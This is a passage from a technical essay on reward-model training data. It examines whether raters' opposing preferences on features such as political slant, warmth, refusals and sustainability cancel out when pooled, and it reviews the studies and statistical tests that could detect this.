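A better test would give many people the same few answers, some with moral comment and some without. OpenAI used a similar design in which participants ranked four answers to questions where the ideal behaviour is debatable, and three of the answers represented different realistic opinions about how to respond. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released rankings for contested prompts together with the values behind people's choices. Such data could show whether people who value moral guidance and people who value being left alone choose opposite answers.

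### Warmth and human-like talk

Most people appear to like some warmth. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues measured "relationship-seeking", in which a chatbot presents itself as a companion instead of a tool. Each extra point of relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale added 1.1 points to an answer's rating. Training on people's preferences also raised the models' scores for this trait by 0.63. If raters' preferences about the trait had cancelled out, it would have had no such effect on ratings.

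For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, a similar majority, 76 per cent, said they would like an AI more human-like than the one they had just used.

In a second experiment, the team varied the chatbot in two ways for 2,400 people in six countries. They changed its manner by giving it a human name, informal language, emojis and a variable response speed. They changed its warmth by having it show empathy and ask friendly follow-up questions. Participants then played a game in which they could entrust points to the chatbot. They entrusted almost the same number to the most human-like version as to the least.

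Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them. This is not a clear case of opposite effects cancelling to zero overall, because the overall zero comes from the game and the national differences come from questionnaires. The Japanese participants also reacted badly to the informal manner without the added warmth, so their response is weak evidence about warmth itself. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory.

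Trust also differs from preference, because a person can enjoy a friendly chatbot without trusting it more. For a global pool of raters, majority override is more likely. The reward model would favour warmth, and people who find it intrusive would get more of it than they want. Kirk and colleagues also worry that traits people reward in a short conversation may harm them over time.

### Animals and the environment

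Public reward models favoured the left-leaning statement most clearly on climate change and animal rights, so there is no sign that they give political stance zero weight on those topics. But preferences between policy statements are a poor guide to preferences between everyday answers. People who agree about climate policy could easily disagree about whether they want a meatless alternative when they ask for a stew recipe, or the emissions of each flight when they plan a holiday.

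These topics also come up when people aren't looking for an argument. Of the topics that Kirk and colleagues identified in the original PRISM conversations, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation. A developer should therefore measure concern for animals or the environment separately in political questions and in ordinary requests. In ordinary requests, raters may be indifferent rather than divided, or they may rarely see two answers that differ in this concern.

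### Properties at risk

The evidence that raters have strong, nearly equal preferences in opposite directions is clearest for political slant. Refusals and admitted uncertainty are the next most promising properties to study, because both matter in everyday use and researchers have not yet established how raters divide on them. The table below also includes the properties from safety research.

| Property | Opposite directions shown? | Near balance? | Do compared answers differ? | What is lost if it cancels | Strength of evidence |
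|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political slant | Yes, in the United States | Yes, if each side makes half the choices | Sometimes, but most models lean the same way | A check on the lean the model already has | Strong for ratings, but public reward models are not at zero |
| Taking a stand on politics | Only among some individuals | No; both sides favour balance on average | Often | Straight answers for some, neutrality for others | Strong that it mostly doesn't cancel |
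| Admitting uncertainty | Not yet | Unknown; hedging has almost no average effect | Often | Warnings that an answer may be wrong | Weak, but worth testing |
| Facts that divide people by party | No | Unknown | Probably seldom | A reason to state unwelcome truths | Conjecture |
| Religious or traditional against secular values | Hints only | Even in some opinion surveys; unknown for answers | On few questions | Respect for either set of values | Weak |
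| Moral comment on a request | Plausible, not shown | Unknown | Sometimes | Usually little; occasionally a useful reminder | Indirect |
| Warmth and human-like talk | Possibly between countries | No; most people like it | Often | A limit on false intimacy, or comfort for those who want it | Moderate that it doesn't cancel overall |
| Concern for animals or the environment | Not for answers | No, for political statements | Seldom in ordinary requests | Attention to harms that fall on others | Weak |
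| Refusing borderline requests | Plausible | Possible at moderate risk | Often | A sensible line between help and caution | Moderate; nobody has measured the camps |
| Threshold for harm | Mostly a difference of degree | Unknown for the few exceptions | Yes, in safety data | Protection for people with stricter standards | Fairly strong that it doesn't cancel |
| Racist language | No, a difference of degree | Does not arise | Only if developers include such answers | Protection for the people it targets | Fairly strong that it doesn't cancel |
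| Swearing | Plausible, not shown | Unknown | Sometimes | Little | Weak |
| Dialect | No | Unknown | Rarely | Perhaps nothing, since zero may be the best weight | Weak; an unwanted penalty is likelier |

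## What data can tell cancellation from indifference

Many entries in that table are "unknown" because the studies behind them collected ratings or choices in a form that can't distinguish cancellation from indifference. Developers collecting new data can avoid this by recording a few more details about each choice.

### Three explanations of an even vote

Raters may split evenly over whether an answer should take a stand because they form two firm camps, because they are all unsure and pick more or less at random, or because they wanted to say "neither" but had to pick an answer.

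Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of the votes can separate these explanations. They count a choice of answer A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and "neither" as 0, and imagine asking each rater many times, so that every rater has an average response between −1 and +1. Three numbers then describe what a group thinks about a pair:

- The average preference is the mean of the raters' average responses.
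- Persistent disagreement is the variance of those average responses. It leaves out one person's changes of mind.
- The undecided share is how often raters would answer "neither" if they could.

If raters who want "neither" toss a fair coin when forced to choose, A's share of the vote is (1 + average preference) / 2. This formula doesn't include persistent disagreement or the undecided share, so we can't estimate either from the votes, however many we collect. When the vote is even, persistent disagreement can be anything from 0 to 1 minus the undecided share.

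### Asking the same rater twice

If some raters judge the same pair twice, a developer can measure persistent disagreement. One rater's two choices differ only if the rater wavers. Choices by two different raters can also differ because the raters want different things. Saravanan and colleagues show that

disagreement rate between raters − disagreement rate within a rater = persistent disagreement / 2

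The proof codes each choice as +1 or −1. The product of two choices is then +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the disagreement rate is (1 − average product) / 2. For two different raters, the average product is the square of the average preference. For one rater asked twice, it is the average of the raters' squared responses. Subtracting the first average product from the second gives the variance, which is the persistent disagreement.

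In the company's case, supporters choose the stand 88.1 per cent of the time and opponents 11.9 per cent, so their average responses are +0.76 and −0.76 and persistent disagreement is 0.58. Two raters picked at random disagree 50 per cent of the time, while a single rater asked twice gives different answers 21 per cent of the time (2 × 0.881 × 0.119). The gap between these rates is 29 percentage points, which is half of 0.58. If everyone were unsure, both rates would be 50 per cent and the gap would be zero.

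| What raters think | Vote for A | Two raters disagree | One rater changes answer | Would choose "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are unsure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal camps at +2 and −2 | 50% | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| All want "neither" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half want "neither", half are in the two camps | 50% | 50% | 35% | 50% |

Persistent disagreement isn't enough to establish cancellation, because it can also be above zero under majority override or when all raters lean the same way. It is 0.56 when the camps divide 60–40, and 0.12 when half the raters are at +0.5 and half at +3.5. To establish cancellation, the vote must also be close to even. If the vote is exactly even and persistent disagreement is above zero, some raters must lean each way, because the raters' average responses could not average to zero if they all had the same sign.

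The proof assumes that a rater's second choice doesn't depend on the first, but people remember their answers. If unsure raters repeated their first choice from memory 58 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random, they would change their answer 21 per cent of the time, the same rate as the two firm camps. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend putting at least 20 other items between a pair and its repeat, and using a separate session where possible. It also makes sense to swap the order of the answers the second time, so that a habit of clicking on the left one isn't mistaken for a preference.

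### Letting raters choose neither

Asking the same question again can't distinguish raters who are unsure from raters who want "neither", since both groups change their answers half the time. A "neither" button can separate those two groups, but it can't distinguish unsure raters from firm camps, because no one in either group would press it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and the button together determine all three numbers.

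Without a "no preference" button, even the average preference is uncertain unless we know how raters break ties. Raters who have no preference but must choose may not split evenly between the answers. Suppose half the raters prefer B, 10 per cent prefer A, and the remaining 40 per cent have no preference and click on the longer answer, which is A. The vote is 50–50, although those with a preference favour B by five to one.

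Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference from internal conflict as reasons a person might decline to choose. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and a thousand strangers is torn. A rater could be torn in the same way over a chatbot's answer about a medicine, wanting both a clear instruction and an honest admission of doubt. If the form has a single "neither" button, this rater looks the same as one who doesn't care, so separate buttons for indifference and conflict are better.

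In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even with one button for both states. Flanigan and Si also point out that no button can capture preferences about a system's behaviour as a whole. For example, a rater who wants a chatbot to lean left no more often than it leans right can't express this by choosing between two answers to one question.

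### How many repeats a test needs

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much data is enough to classify a pair as mostly noise, persistently disputed or often undecided. The developer sets one threshold for persistent disagreement and another for the undecided share. For a single pair, the number of raters who must answer twice is

(32 / margin²) × ln(6 / chance of error)

The margin is how far the true values lie from the thresholds. With a margin of 0.15 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the guarantee requires about 6,800 raters, 27,200 single choices and 430 choices with a "neither" button.

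These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because the proof allows for the worst case. An ordinary standard-error calculation for an evenly split pair gives about 680 repeats for the same precision. Firm camps can be detected with far fewer. If 50 raters judge a pair twice, about 25 should change their answer if everyone is unsure, but only 10 or 11 if the camps are at +2 and −2. A developer who concludes that there are camps when 17 or fewer change would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time in either situation. Mild camps are much harder to detect. At +0.5 and −0.5, raters change their answer 47 per cent of the time instead of 50, and about 2,500 repeats are needed to put that difference three standard errors from zero.

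Few developers will ask even 50 people to judge one pair twice. A single pair also can't show what raters are divided over, since the answer that states a position may be shorter or blunter too. The practical solution is to pool many pairs that differ in the same property.

To do this, a developer counts each choice as +1 if the rater picked the answer with more of the property and −1 otherwise, then multiplies the same rater's choices on two different pairs instead of using repeats of one pair. Ten pairs per rater give 45 products, so 500 raters give 22,500. If all these raters were indifferent and the answers were otherwise balanced, the average product would have a standard error of about 0.007. Even camps at +0.5 and −0.5, whose persistent disagreement is only 0.06, would be easy to detect. Memory is also less of a problem, because no rater sees the same pair twice.

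This extension goes beyond what Saravanan and colleagues prove. It also assumes that a rater's view of the property stays the same from one pair to the next. A rater who wants opinions about films but not about elections would look inconsistent, so the pairs should be grouped by topic. If answers that take a stand are usually shorter, disagreement about length would produce the same pattern as disagreement about taking a stand.

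### What linked choices can and cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, proving that without information about raters, no method in a class covering most practical learning methods can reliably estimate how much preferences vary. Knowing that two choices came from the same person is enough for an approximate estimate, even if the choices concerned different questions. They train a second model to predict how likely one rater is to make both of two given choices, then apply it with the same choice as both inputs. A random code can link each rater's choices, so the developer doesn't need to know who the raters are.

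The estimate is approximate because the method treats the curved relation between scores and choices as nearly linear. With camps at +2 and −2, the true variance is 4, but the formula gives about 2.3 even with a perfect second model. The estimate is accurate enough to detect a split but not to measure its strength.

Two choices per rater also aren't enough to show which side has the stronger preference. The earlier group, with 40 per cent of raters at +4 and 60 per cent at −1.525, splits its votes evenly, and its raters change their answer 19 per cent of the time. Both results stay the same if all the signs are reversed. A third choice distinguishes the two groups. In the original group, 38 per cent of raters would choose the stand all three times and 33 per cent would reject it all three times. In the reversed group, these figures are swapped.

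Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are necessary in general. They want to rank AI models by their average usefulness to people who may want different things. If p is a rater's chance of choosing A and q is the chance of choosing B, the rater's log-odds equal an endless sum:

(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

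A developer can estimate each term directly, because p² is the chance that the rater chooses A twice in a row, p³ the chance of three times in a row, and so on. With ten repeats, the developer can estimate the first ten terms. For a rater whose true weight is 2, the first term is 0.76, and the sum is 1.14 after two terms, 1.63 after five and 1.87 after ten.

The omitted part shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/d, where d is the smallest difference in average usefulness that matters. Halving d therefore adds a roughly constant number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. The obvious method, which fits a score for each rater within the allowed range and averages the scores, requires a number of repeats that grows with the square of 1/d.

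Most raters don't need to answer the same question many times. Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that randomly chooses the number of repeats for each rater and task. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 on average. Ordinary voting data still aren't enough, because people rarely repeat a comparison. In January 2024, Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

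### Answers that differ in the property

More repeats don't help if raters never see answers that differ in the property. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's answers differ in the values they express. They gave 21 language models 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and used an AI judge to classify the answers. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers from one model included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression.

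People's choices varied much more. The team asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among a standard answer and three others, two expressing opposite values and one balancing them. In every country, participants' average scores clustered around "balanced", with substantial numbers on each side. Such a spread could make preferences cancel, but part of it must be chance. Each participant saw 20 requests, probably about seven for each pair of opposite values. Someone who picked at random among the three value-based answers would have an average score noticeably to one side of "balanced" about a third of the time.

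Fine-tuning can fail to teach a model a value when the answers being compared lack variety. Zhang and colleagues took questions from PRISM and had an AI judge choose, in every pair of answers, the one that better fitted a single value, such as tradition, so there were no opposing preferences to cancel out. Yet models fine-tuned on choices among ordinary answers hardly moved towards that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values". The same judge preferred models fine-tuned on choices among these answers to the original model in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

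A developer who finds a near-zero weight on a property should first count how many pairs of answers differ in that property. If there are few, the developer can ask a model to write answers that differ in it and collect new choices from raters.

Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median rater made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained their choice in 44 per cent of comparisons. Developers can therefore compare different raters on the same answers and follow one rater across many answers.

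Raters in Community Alignment picked one answer out of four, and a pick alone doesn't show whether the rater cared. The answers were deliberately varied, which makes contested pairs more common than in ordinary data. The dataset can help show that raters are split over a property, but the developer must still check whether the answers in the pairs used to train a particular reward model differed in that property.

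### Choices that are not stable preferences

All this assumes that raters have preferences to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many don't, citing decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion or formed one on the spot. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 per cent of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

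The team also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings were more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent of cases. Less consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests.

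That last figure doesn't show that nearly a fifth of the original labels were wrong. In a simulation that drew five raters for each request, keeping only the more consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, but keeping only the less consistent ones also changed it on 11. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It rises when a rater's scores vary across requests on the same theme, so a careful rater who sees real differences between those requests can look unreliable.

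Unstable choices are a good reason to doubt cancellation when the only evidence is an even vote. They are a much weaker objection to the test with repeats, because wavering makes raters disagree with themselves more often but doesn't add to persistent disagreement between them. If raters in the company's two camps chose at random a fifth of the time, they would change their answers 31 per cent of the time instead of 21. That rate would still be easy to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected of indifferent raters.

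Repeats can't distinguish raters who want different things from raters who interpret the criteria differently. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each is consistent, so they keep disagreeing, even if they would agree once they understood the task the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria. If the instructions caused the split, the developer should rewrite them before concluding that people want different things.

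### What to collect

Most public preference datasets can't support these tests. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, report that the major ones either have a single rater per item or merge several raters' labels into one. They urge developers to publish each rater's labels, and cite HelpSteer2 as an example. Its creators first released only the average of several raters' scores, but later released the individual scores.

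| What to record | What it helps to establish | A practical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A code for each rater | Whether disagreement lies between people or within them | A random code, kept the same across sessions |
| Several comparisons per rater on each suspected property | Whether a rater leans the same way each time | About ten, grouped by topic |
| Some exact repeats | How often raters change their minds | 5–8% of items, at least 20 items apart |
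| "No preference" and "can't decide" as separate options | Whether the form forced a choice | Two extra buttons |
| Strength of preference | Whether the split concerns something trivial | One question after each choice |
| Answers that differ in the property | Whether raters had anything to judge | Deliberately varied answers for some prompts |
| Reasons for some choices | Whether raters understood the task differently | One sentence on a sample of items |

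Rater codes matter most, because a developer needs them to use either repeats or several comparisons per rater. The codes also let the developer estimate each rater's slope on a feature. Information about raters' age, country or politics helps check whether they resemble the chatbot's users, but it can't replace the codes.

Recording the strength of each opinion can't replace repeated ratings either. One participant in PluriHarms scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for the same thing at 0. Both scores look like strong opinions, and we can tell that at least one was not only because the participant rated both requests.

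Repeating some items can add little to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of five raters labelling 2,000 items each at 50 cents a label. Repeating 5 per cent of the items adds 500 labels, or $250 to a budget of $5,000. This design is poorly suited to finding cancellation, though. Five raters are too few to show how a population divides, and if only a tenth of the pairs differ in the suspected property, only about 50 of the 500 repeats will concern it. The developer would learn more for the same money by spreading the labels over several hundred people and repeating only pairs that differ in the property.

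## Testing preference data for cancelled features

A developer can test whether raters' preferences about a property cancel if the dataset has rater codes and enough pairs of answers that differ in that property, and the simplest test only requires counting.

### Counting each rater's choices

Suppose 200 raters each make 20 comparisons between an answer that takes a stand and one that doesn't. The developer counts how often each rater chose the answer that takes a stand. If nobody cares, each choice is like a coin toss, so the totals average 10 and nearly all fall between 6 and 14. If half the raters put a weight of +1 on taking a stand and the other half put −1, the average is still 10, but one group's totals centre on 14.6 and the other's on 5.4.

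The two cases differ in variance, the average squared distance from the mean. One coin toss has a variance of 1/4, so 20 tosses have a variance of 5. In the two camps, random variation in each rater's choices contributes 3.9 (20 × 0.731 × 0.269). Each camp's average is also 4.6 away from 10, which adds the square of that distance, about 21.4, for a total of about 25.

| Raters | Average total out of 20 | Variance of totals |
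|---|---|---|
| All indifferent | 10 | 5 |
| 50% at +1, 50% at −1 | 10 | 25 |
| 50% at +2, 50% at −2 | 10 | 60 |
| 80% at +1, 20% at −1 | 12.8 | 18 |
| All at +1 | 14.6 | 4 |

An average near 10 with a variance well above 5 suggests cancellation. The 80–20 group also has a high variance, but its average has moved towards the majority, so it is a case of majority override. With 200 indifferent raters, the measured variance would have a standard error of only about 0.5. Even two camps with very mild preferences, at +0.25 and −0.25, would raise the variance to about 6.5, which is three standard errors above 5.

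### The procedure in four steps

Real answers differ in many ways at once, and raters usually see different pairs. Regression extends the count to such data:

1. List the features to test.
2. Score each pair on each feature: +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ.
3. Estimate the pooled weight from everyone's choices, and the spread of the rater slopes, which is their standard deviation after removing chance variation.
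4. Flag features with a pooled weight near zero and a clear spread.

The list of features to test can begin with properties that people are likely to disagree about, such as political slant or refusals. A developer can add features found automatically in the text, but the search should not use raters' choices. A cancelled feature doesn't help predict pooled choices, so a method that selects good predictors will tend to discard it.

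An AI judge can do the scoring, with people checking a sample. The developer should include length and other obvious differences in the regression and repeat it for each topic.

Step 3 uses the pooled weight because the average rater slope can be well above zero when the pooled weight is zero, as in the earlier group with a smaller but more consistent camp. A developer who checked only the average slope would miss the cancellation.

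For step 4, the developer should decide what counts as "near zero" before looking at the results. One reasonable rule is that the weight's whole 95 per cent confidence interval must lie between −0.1 and +0.1. A weight that is statistically indistinguishable from zero is not enough, because in a small dataset almost every feature has one.

### Finding features automatically

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps on public data in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, although they aimed to describe what raters prefer, not to find cancellation. Their method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list of numbers that describes how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret those numbers.

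The next step uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained to rebuild each difference from a few signals. It has 32 signals and uses about four for each pair. Because there are so few, each signal tends to represent a recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. A signal's sign shows which answer has more of the feature.

A language model then reads five pairs with high values of a signal and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second language model uses that description to label 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these labels match the signal better than expected by chance. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects raters' choices, adjusting for length.

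This method can find cancelled features because the autoencoder takes only the answers as input. Movva and colleagues compared it with Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices. Of the top 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted choices. But a developer looking for cancellation should also study the features that did not predict choices.

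Several checks suggest that the features are meaningful. On average, they achieved 67 per cent of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, at least one of a pair's four active features matched the rater's written explanation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features chosen at random. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features helpful for understanding preferences.

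None of these checks shows whether the list includes every important cancelled feature. Such features would add nothing to the accuracy of pooled predictions. A rare property may also have no signal of its own. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of signals from 32 to 128 on Community Alignment, the number of distinct, readable features rose from 24 to 72. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers and note that text embeddings probably don't capture correctness. A developer who wants to test candour about facts should therefore add it to the list by hand.

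### Conflicts between datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that some features raise an answer's chance of winning in one dataset and lower it in another. On Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's public dataset, helping with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points.

To compare datasets more directly, the researchers had an AI judge score 12 features on 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Arena and Reddit but lowered it in Anthropic's data. Arena users strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM participants disliked more than any other feature tested. Reddit users preferred answers that emphasised harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment raters preferred answers that didn't.

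Developers often train one model on several datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences in such a mixture "may wash out" or have unexpected effects. This is plausible, but the effects would cancel only if the datasets were mixed in particular proportions. If the two refusal effects applied to the same kind of request, Anthropic's data would have to supply about 69 per cent of the relevant pairs to balance Arena's stronger effect. A reward model may also distinguish the datasets by their prompts and learn a different preference for each.

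These conflicts need not reflect different values, since Reddit readers upvote comments for an audience, while Anthropic's raters followed instructions. A developer can check for the problem by keeping dataset labels and estimating a separate slope for each dataset, as if each were a rater.

The Arena result also shows that a small share of the data can control an important property. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest contrast between a refusal and an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the changed data chose the safe answer in 46.2 per cent of a benchmark's safety tests, up from 8.9 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. The model's other scores did not fall detectably. When the team used the same correction to recalculate Arena's chatbot ratings, 16 of 30 changed by at least 50 points.

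### What divides Community Alignment raters

Community Alignment includes rater codes, so Movva and colleagues could also fit a separate regression for each rater. They then combined the raters' slopes, allowing for the uncertainty in each and assuming that the slopes follow a bell curve. The table gives the curve's centre and spread for the five features whose slopes vary most between raters and the five whose slopes vary least. The last column follows from the curve. Movva and colleagues report the 18 per cent for prose themselves.

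| Feature of the answer | Mean slope | Spread | Raters leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No economic framing | +0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |
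| No culturally specific framing | +0.05 | 0.08 | 27% |
| Emotions and psychological well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |
| No discussion of food | +0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The most divisive features all have clear average slopes. Most raters prefer lists to prose, and a minority prefers prose, so this is majority override. The same is true of sustainability, on a smaller scale. Raters divide most evenly over emotions, food and outdoor activities, but the spread for these features is small, so they look much more like indifference than cancellation.

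The slopes may look weaker than they are, because they measure the effect of one standard deviation of the feature. Each feature is absent from most pairs, so a pair that differs in it is well over one standard deviation from zero. For example, the feature "prose instead of a list" appears in 16 per cent of pairs. If the signal is equally strong whenever it appears, such a pair is 1/√0.16, or 2.5, standard deviations from zero. The mean slope in these pairs is then about −0.9 and the spread about 1.05. The same conversion predicts the published changes in win rate to within five points for all ten features.

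On this scale, the spread for food is still only about 0.26. A rater one standard deviation from the average would choose the kind of answer they prefer about 56 or 57 per cent of the time. This is evidence against strong cancellation on the near-zero features in the table.

But the table covers only ten of the 31 features. A separate table gives the average effects of all 31, and four that are missing from the first table changed the win rate by no more than three points. One of these four is close to the company's death-penalty case. A response with this feature says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances instead of giving a definite recommendation. The feature appeared in 12 per cent of pairs and raised the win rate by one point.

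Movva and colleagues do not give this feature's spread, but it must lie between 0.08 and 0.21, because the feature is neither among the five most divisive nor among the five least. In pairs that differ in the feature, the spread would be between 0.23 and 0.61. A rater one standard deviation from the average would then pick the preferred kind of answer between 56 and 65 per cent of the time. Mild cancellation is therefore possible, but not a split between two groups with preferences as strong as those of the company's two groups. Because the feature covers both ordinary advice and disputed questions, raters could still be more strongly split on particular topics.

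Mentioning sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75 per cent of Community Alignment raters identify as centre or left-leaning. The examples suggest that raters may have disliked off-topic answers. Someone who asked for elegant outfits got advice about renting clothes, and someone who wanted to build a website got advice about green hosting. To learn what raters think about sustainability, a developer would need to separate prompts where it is relevant from prompts where it isn't.

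Movva and colleagues also tested whether the weights varied with raters' age, country, education, gender or politics, and they report 17 significant differences. Sustainability varied with both politics and country, and cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics. The table gives only p-values, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the groups were alike, so it doesn't show whether the groups have opposite preferences.

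One of the 17 differences concerns avoiding the subject of food, a feature whose slope is near zero on average and varies with politics. This fits the pattern of cancellation, but the effect is tiny and the evidence is weak. The researchers corrected for testing 31 features but not for testing five kinds of groups. Correcting for all 155 tests would leave 11 of the 17 differences significant, but not the one for food.

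### How the assumed curve affects the shares

The figures of 18 per cent for prose and 10 per cent for sustainability assume that raters' slopes follow a bell curve, which always puts some raters on the other side of zero. If 56 per cent of raters had a slope of zero on prose and the rest had a slope of −0.85, the mean and spread would be the same as in the table, but no rater would prefer prose.

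*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes the same problem in real choices between AI answers. The researchers used a mixed logit, a model in which the weight each person gives a feature comes from a distribution of an assumed shape. A version that allowed some users to prefer less accurate answers fitted about as well as one that did not. A third version implied that 32 per cent of users would choose a moderately accurate answer over a highly accurate but otherwise identical one. The data could not distinguish users who ignore accuracy from users who mildly prefer less of it.

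Developers should therefore be cautious about reporting what share of raters holds the minority view. The shape of the distribution matters less for detecting cancellation, because an average slope of zero with a clear spread means that some raters lean each way, whatever the shape.

### Comparing known groups

If each rater has made only a few choices, a developer can pool the choices within each group of raters and compare the groups' weights. This needs much less data per person, but it detects only disagreements between the chosen groups. Asking raters directly about the property usually produces the groups that match it most closely. For the death-penalty case, the company could ask raters whether a chatbot should give its opinion, then compare the choices of those who said yes with the choices of those who said no.

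The comparison should still allow for differences between individuals. Otherwise, a few people who contribute many choices can make two groups look different by chance. Maurer and colleagues allowed for individual differences in their study of harmful language. In one dataset, seven effects remained after their analysis, and only two of these involved a feature of the text that affected groups differently. Such effects could reveal cancellation, although these two concerned how offensive people found a text rather than which text they preferred.

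### Mixtures and learned reward features

Developers can use a mixture model to look for hidden groups instead of asking raters who they are. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) points out that mixture models such as MiCRo predict preferences better but don't show what their components represent. A developer would have to test each component on named features, for example by checking whether one rewards taking a stand and another penalises it. Raheja and Pochhi also report that pairwise choices alone can't identify the hidden groups, which is a problem if the data have no rater codes.

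*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses rater codes to learn features and each rater's weights together. A shared network gives each answer a short list of numbers, called features, and each rater has one weight per feature. A rater's score for an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for it. Statisticians call such a model low-rank because a few shared features account for many people's preferences.

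The researchers tested this with artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of text, such as length and the number of adverbs. When raters were equally likely to like or dislike a feature, their preferences cancelled on average. The low-rank model's accuracy hardly fell in this case if it had learned at least 32 features. With ten choices from each new rater, it predicted about 70 per cent of that rater's preferences correctly.

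Barreto and colleagues took a pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer to each new rater. This did no better than using the pooled model unchanged, which suggests that pooled training had not produced features that could represent the differences between raters. A developer who suspects cancellation should therefore go back to the raters' original choices, because the pooled model's features may not be enough to detect it.

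The artificial raters were perfectly consistent and their preferences on different features were independent, so the test was easier than one on real data would be. In a more realistic test, the researchers used existing reward models as raters. The low-rank model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but only after the researchers removed pairs on which two or fewer of these raters disagreed with the majority.

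The learned features also have no names, and their individual weights have no fixed meaning. Doubling a feature and halving every rater's weight on it leaves every score the same, as does blending two features and adjusting the weights to match. A developer can avoid this problem by looking instead at the model's predictions of how strongly each rater prefers one answer in a pair over the other. The developer can collect the pairs where these predictions average near zero but vary widely across raters, then read them to find what they have in common.

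### Randomisation tests

*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) presents a test of whether an attribute in a conjoint experiment matters to anyone, in any combination with the other attributes. The test doesn't rely on the attribute's average effect.

The researchers assigned the attributes at random, so if the attribute being tested makes no difference, replacing its values with new random ones should not change any pattern in the data. To test this, they calculate a statistic from the real data, redraw the attribute's values many times while keeping the choices and other attributes fixed, and recalculate the statistic each time. If 4 of 99 redrawn datasets give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.05. The p-value is valid for any statistic and any number of respondents.

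Ham and colleagues applied the test to an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each judged five pairs of hypothetical immigrants. The standard analysis found no significant average difference between immigrants from Mexico and Europe, with a p-value of 0.27. The randomisation test gave 0.042. When they added a measure of how much warmer respondents felt towards their own ethnic group than towards others, the randomisation test gave 0.019, although the measure was available for only 1,135 people.

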